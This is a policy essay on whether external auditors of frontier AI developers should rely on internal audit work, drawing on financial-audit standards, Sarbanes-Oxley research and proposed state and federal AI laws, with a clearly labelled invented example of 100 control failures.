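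Illinois will also make it fairly easy to see which developers must be audited. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring software. A developer could stay off the Illinois list by not filing when it should, but it would risk a penalty of $1,000 a day.

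Assessors who are present all year mostly report in private, while those who publish their findings mostly visit once a year. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment comes closest to combining year-round presence with public reporting, but it covers only the largest developers.

Few of the checks cover both compliance and adequacy. Internal audit can examine both, but neither the public nor the government normally sees its findings.

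### When one auditor may use another's work

External financial auditors have long had to decide how much to use internal auditors' work in place of some of their own testing, a practice they call reliance. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard AS 2605 covers reliance in audits of the accounts, and AS 2201 covers it in audits of the controls over financial reporting. Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 610. None of the three standards requires an external auditor to rely on internal audit.

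Before relying on internal auditors, the external auditor has to assess them:

- **Objectivity.** Under AS 2605, the external auditor considers whom the head of internal audit reports to, whether that person has direct access to the board, and whether the board oversees decisions to hire or dismiss them. It also matters whether internal auditors examine departments where they recently worked.
- **Competence.** The external auditor considers the internal auditors' experience, qualifications and supervision, and the quality of their working papers.
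- **Method.** ISA 610 also requires a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control. This separates an internal audit function from other employees who check things.

AS 2201 forbids an external auditor to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are, or of people with little competence, however objective they are. Applied to an AI developer, this rule would exclude the work of a highly skilled team of safety testers that reported to the head of product, as well as that of an independent team of accountants who couldn't read a test log.

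An external auditor may rely more on internal audit when the risk is low and the work requires little judgment. AS 2605 lets the external auditor skip direct testing of some low-risk items, such as whether prepaid assets exist. But internal auditors' work alone is not enough where the accounts depend on uncertain estimates.

The same distinction would work well for AI. An external auditor could reasonably accept most of internal audit's results on tasks that take little judgment, such as matching fifty test logs with fifty release dates. The external auditor should directly do the work that takes a lot of judgment, such as deciding whether a biological test can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

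The external auditor must also test the internal auditors' work. AS 2605 lets it recheck some of the items they examined or examine similar ones, and ISA 610 requires it to redo some of the work. Suppose internal audit reports that 21 of a developer's 24 releases had valid tests on time. The external auditor might check the original logs for six of the 21 and search the computing records for a release missing from the list of 24. If one of the six logs had the wrong date, the external auditor would have to do much more of the testing itself.

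Some judgments always belong to the external auditor. Under AS 2605, these include how large the risks are, how large an error must be to matter, whether the tests were sufficient, and whether significant estimates are reasonable. ISA 610 reserves all significant judgments for the external auditor. It also requires the auditor to consider whether, after relying on internal audit as planned, it would still be involved enough to take sole responsibility for the opinion. In Illinois, the equivalent judgments would include whether three missed tests were a "material" deviation and whether the developer had "substantially complied".

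### Would the AI laws allow reliance?

None of the AI texts in the table has a rule on whether external auditors may rely on internal auditors' work. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing include rules on this. An Illinois auditor could therefore argue that reliance is allowed. The audit report must describe the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed, which should reveal heavy reliance unless the developer redacts that part.

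The FRONTIER Act is stricter for IVOs. The U.S. House text lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO, which a developer's own employees could hardly do. The IVO could still read internal audit's reports, because the developer must provide any records that are reasonably necessary. But the head of the assessment must certify that the IVO's report is accurate and omits nothing material, so an IVO that copied internal audit's conclusions would take a serious risk.

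External auditors can rely on a developer's internal audit function only if it examines safety, and developers have published little evidence that theirs do. A company that wanted a cheaper external audit in 2028 would need to build such a team early enough for the external auditor to have about a year of its work to assess.

### Two reports on the same controls

American companies already combine internal and external checks on their financial controls. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's external auditor to report on the same controls, although many smaller companies are exempt.

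In practice, managers first list the controls whose failure could let a serious error into the accounts, such as the approval of large payments. Staff test those controls, often with internal audit's help. The outside auditor then does its own tests, relies on some of the company's work, and forms its own opinion. Neither managers nor the auditor can call the controls effective if they find a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would let through an error large enough to matter to investors. The act also bars an accounting firm from running internal audit for a company whose accounts it audits.

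A similar arrangement at an AI developer would require managers to state each year whether, for example, the software that blocks untested models works. An outside auditor would then confirm or contradict them. Illinois has only the outside audit, because managers don't have to publish their own assessment. Requiring one would give the auditor a specific claim to test and make it harder for managers to claim ignorance if a control failed.

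There is reasonable evidence that the outside report adds value. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham found in 2011 that outside auditors had detected about three-quarters of the unfixed control deficiencies in their sample, and that companies tended to rate the deficiencies as less severe than the auditors did. The three-quarters figure may overstate the auditors' contribution, because companies had probably fixed many of the problems they found themselves. The difference in severity ratings is more relevant to AI, where much depends on whether a company calls a problem serious.

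Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues reported in 2009 that the return investors demanded from a company changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points when auditors confirmed that its controls had improved or worsened. This gives managers a financial reason to fix weak controls, although investors may not react as strongly to a weakness in safety testing.

Companies subject to both reports spent an average of $2.87 million a year on compliance before a 2007 reform and $2.33 million afterward, according to a 2009 survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reform dropped a requirement that the auditor's own work provide the principal evidence for its opinion, let auditors rely more on the company's testing, and told them to concentrate on the biggest risks. Greater reliance on company testing probably accounts for some of the savings, but companies were also getting better at the work.

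Researchers disagree about whether the outside report is worth its cost for small companies. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below a size threshold and found that section 404 led them to report earnings more cautiously but reduced small companies' market value. In 2011, William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson suggested that a management report combined with an ordinary audit of the accounts might be a cheaper alternative.

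Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay reached a less favorable view of the exemption in 2017. They estimated that it had saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They compared this saving with $719 million in lost performance at companies that left weak controls unfixed, and with investors' $935 million overvaluation of companies that hadn't disclosed their weaknesses.

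The dispute about small companies matters less for frontier developers, because a cost of $2.33 million would be less than 0.5 percent of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. But failures are easier to detect in financial controls than in safety controls. When controls over the accounts fail, the error is often discovered later and the company has to correct its published figures, so researchers can see which controls didn't work. A developer with weak safety controls might go years without an accident, and nobody would know whether the controls or good luck had prevented one.

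### An invented example: 100 control failures

This example uses invented numbers to show when a second audit is worth having. Suppose a developer's safety controls fail 100 times in a year. Staff skip some tests, finish others late, and override the release software without approval. Internal audit would find 60 of these failures, and an external auditor doing its own tests would find 50.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Failures found |
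|---|---|---|
| Both test everything, and their misses are independent | 60, plus half of the 40 that internal audit missed | 80 |
| The external auditor relies fully on internal audit | 60, plus nothing | 60 |
| Both test everything, but 30 failures are hidden from both | 60, plus 5/7 of the 10 other failures that internal audit missed | About 67 |

In the first case, the misses are independent, meaning the external auditor is just as likely to find a failure that internal audit missed as one it found. The external audit therefore adds 20 findings. Under full reliance, it adds none because the external auditor only repeats what internal audit reports.

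Full reliance makes the result depend entirely on the internal auditors' honesty. The external auditor would report 60 failures, more than the 50 it would have found alone, and the audit would cost much less. But if managers persuaded the internal auditors to drop 15 findings, the external auditor would report only 45.

The third case is probably the most realistic. In it, 30 failures are hidden from both audits, which leaves 70 to find. Internal audit finds 60 of them and misses 10. The external audit finds 50 of the 70, so it catches about 7 of the 10 that internal audit missed, instead of adding 20 findings. If 40 failures were hidden from both, internal audit would find all of the other 60, and the external audit would add nothing.

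Internal and external auditors can both miss the same failure for ordinary reasons. They may start from the same incomplete register of models, or trust the same test when it fails to draw out a dangerous ability. Staff may never have recorded a decision. Hiring a second team doesn't help much if it reads the same documents and uses the same tests.

The remedy is for internal and external auditors to use different evidence. Internal auditors might start from the release records and the external auditor from the computing records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating those the company chose. In the example, this could reveal some of the 30 hidden failures.

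Selective reliance can find more failures than full reliance or complete duplication. Suppose again that internal and external audit miss failures independently, and that 50 of the 100 failures are routine, such as late tests, while the other 50 involve judgment, such as a badly designed test. Internal audit finds 40 of the routine failures but only 20 of the judgment failures. The external auditor accepts internal audit's routine results with only a few checks and uses the time saved to look for judgment failures. If this raises its success rate on them from 50 to 80 percent, it finds 24 of the 30 that internal audit missed. Together they find 84 failures, compared with 80 if both test everything.

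Selective reliance beats duplication only if the extra time lets the external auditor find more than two-thirds of the harder failures. Extra time may not help with AI, because it is possible that nobody knows how to build a better test.

### The case for replacing the external audit

The best arguments for relying on internal audit alone are cost, secrecy, speed and access. Fees are a smaller part of an external audit's cost than the time it takes from specialists who could be testing models and from staff who have to explain the company's systems to outsiders. With a permanent internal team, the company doesn't have to explain those systems again each time it changes audit firms.

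The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against external audits. Every outside team adds people who know where a developer keeps its model weights and how someone might defeat its safeguards. An audit could therefore increase the catastrophic risk it is meant to reduce, for example if a leaked audit file helped someone steal a dangerous model.

Speed and access matter most for models that only employees use. An internal auditor could learn that researchers had given a new model wider permissions and question them about it the next day. Gomez and colleagues point out that current external checks largely don't cover the risks of internal use before release. They expect internal audit to give deeper and more continuous assurance than most external arrangements.

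These are good reasons to have an internal audit function and to let it do much of the testing, but not to make it the only check. People outside the company also bear the risk, and they have no way of telling an honest internal report from a dishonest one. Even an excellent internal team couldn't solve this problem, because outsiders couldn't verify its quality or its findings. Brundage and colleagues note that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

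Outsiders can also find things insiders have overlooked. In October 2026, METR reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

Speed and access are also weaker arguments for internal audit when the alternative is an embedded evaluator rather than a yearly auditor. If Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 became law, an evaluator assigned by the state could be on site that same Tuesday. Relying on internal audit alone would still save the developer money and better protect its secrets. But letting outsiders work on the developer's computers, as several of the proposals allow, can limit the loss of secrecy.

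Replacing external audit with internal audit is easier to defend when only the company needs the findings. A board that wants to know whether managers have fixed last year's problems can reasonably ask internal audit. A developer whose models are far from the frontier may not need a yearly outside audit. The case for replacement is weakest when a regulator or the public has to decide whether to trust a company with a dangerous model.

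### The case for having both

Internal and external auditors can each do things that the other can't. Schuett describes the Combined Assurance Framework, an approach for coordinating the internal and external bodies that check a company. Without coordination, several teams may examine one risk while nobody examines another. A list of the main risks and who checks each one would expose many of these gaps.

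Internal audit could cover duties that the law leaves out of the external audit. In Illinois, for example, large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must give those who report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and the company's responses with directors and officers, though they need not share a report with anyone it accuses. Internal audit could test whether this process works.

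Internal auditors can also preserve evidence for the external auditor by collecting test logs and the reasons for each release throughout the year. Mina Pizzini, Shu Lin and Douglas Ziegenfuss found in 2015 that financial audits finished about four days sooner when internal auditors had independently done relevant work. That is a small gain, but a safety auditor could benefit far more from having records that nobody else would have kept.

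After an external audit, someone has to check whether managers act on its findings. An internal auditor could test the promised fixes before the next external audit and tell the board if managers had done nothing.

The external audit helps internal auditors in return. Managers may be able to suppress an internal finding, but doing so is riskier if an outsider will later read the file. An external auditor could meet the head of internal audit without managers present and ask which findings managers had tried to change. This would give internal auditors some protection, because if the company dismissed someone who had just criticized a release, it would have to explain why to the external auditor.

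Internal auditors sometimes find what external auditors miss. In 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered about $3.8 billion in false accounting that the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to detect. They could follow odd entries through the company's own systems for weeks. This case is a good reason not to treat internal audit as merely a cheaper version of external audit, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

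### The worry that each lets the other relax

A second check can make the first one worse. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 2004 that adding more guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, for three reasons. A single cause could defeat all the guards at once. Each guard might assume that another would deal with a problem. And managers who felt safer might take more risks.

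The first danger is the shared blind spot in the invented example. The second is that internal audit and the external auditor each try less hard because the other exists, which would also change the example's numbers. Suppose each found only 35 of the 100 failures as a result. If their misses were independent, the company would be paying for two audits that together found about 58 failures, slightly fewer than the 60 that internal audit would have found alone while trying its best.

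At an AI developer, the third danger might be that managers allow a new model to run with fewer restrictions because two teams are going to review the safeguards anyway. If they wouldn't otherwise have taken that risk, the audits would have to catch more problems just to leave the company as safe as before.

Banks provide some evidence for the worry. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines model had often given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge those who brought in revenue.

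Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The outside auditor, KPMG, later told senators that it had known of improper sales practices since 2013 but had concluded that they didn't affect the bank's financial statements. The bank's federal regulator brought charges against the bank's former head of internal audit for failing to do enough about the practices. A serious problem can therefore fall outside one auditor's task without another auditor dealing with it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor could notice that a test was useless, report correctly that the developer had followed its framework, and leave the problem to an IVO that never looked at the test.

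The studies of Sarbanes-Oxley suggest that two checks are better than one, at least for financial controls, and these cases don't show that two are usually worse. The danger is greatest when neither auditor knows what the other has examined, or when readers assume that two reports mean two sets of tests.

Disclosure would help with both problems. An external report could list which tests the external auditor ran, which results it took from internal audit, and how many of those it repeated. If it had repeated only 2 of 50, readers would know that they were mostly relying on the company. The external auditor could also wait until internal audit had finished before choosing which results to repeat. This would keep both teams alert, because nobody would know in advance which work would be repeated.

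Supervisors could also take a more active part. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, whom Schuett cites among the critics of the three lines model, proposed in 2015 that banks' outside auditors and supervisors should form a fourth line and regularly exchange information with internal audit. For AI developers, this would require a public body with enough specialists to understand what the auditors told it. Internal auditors would also have to speak openly to the government, which they may be reluctant to do if their reports could get their employer penalized.
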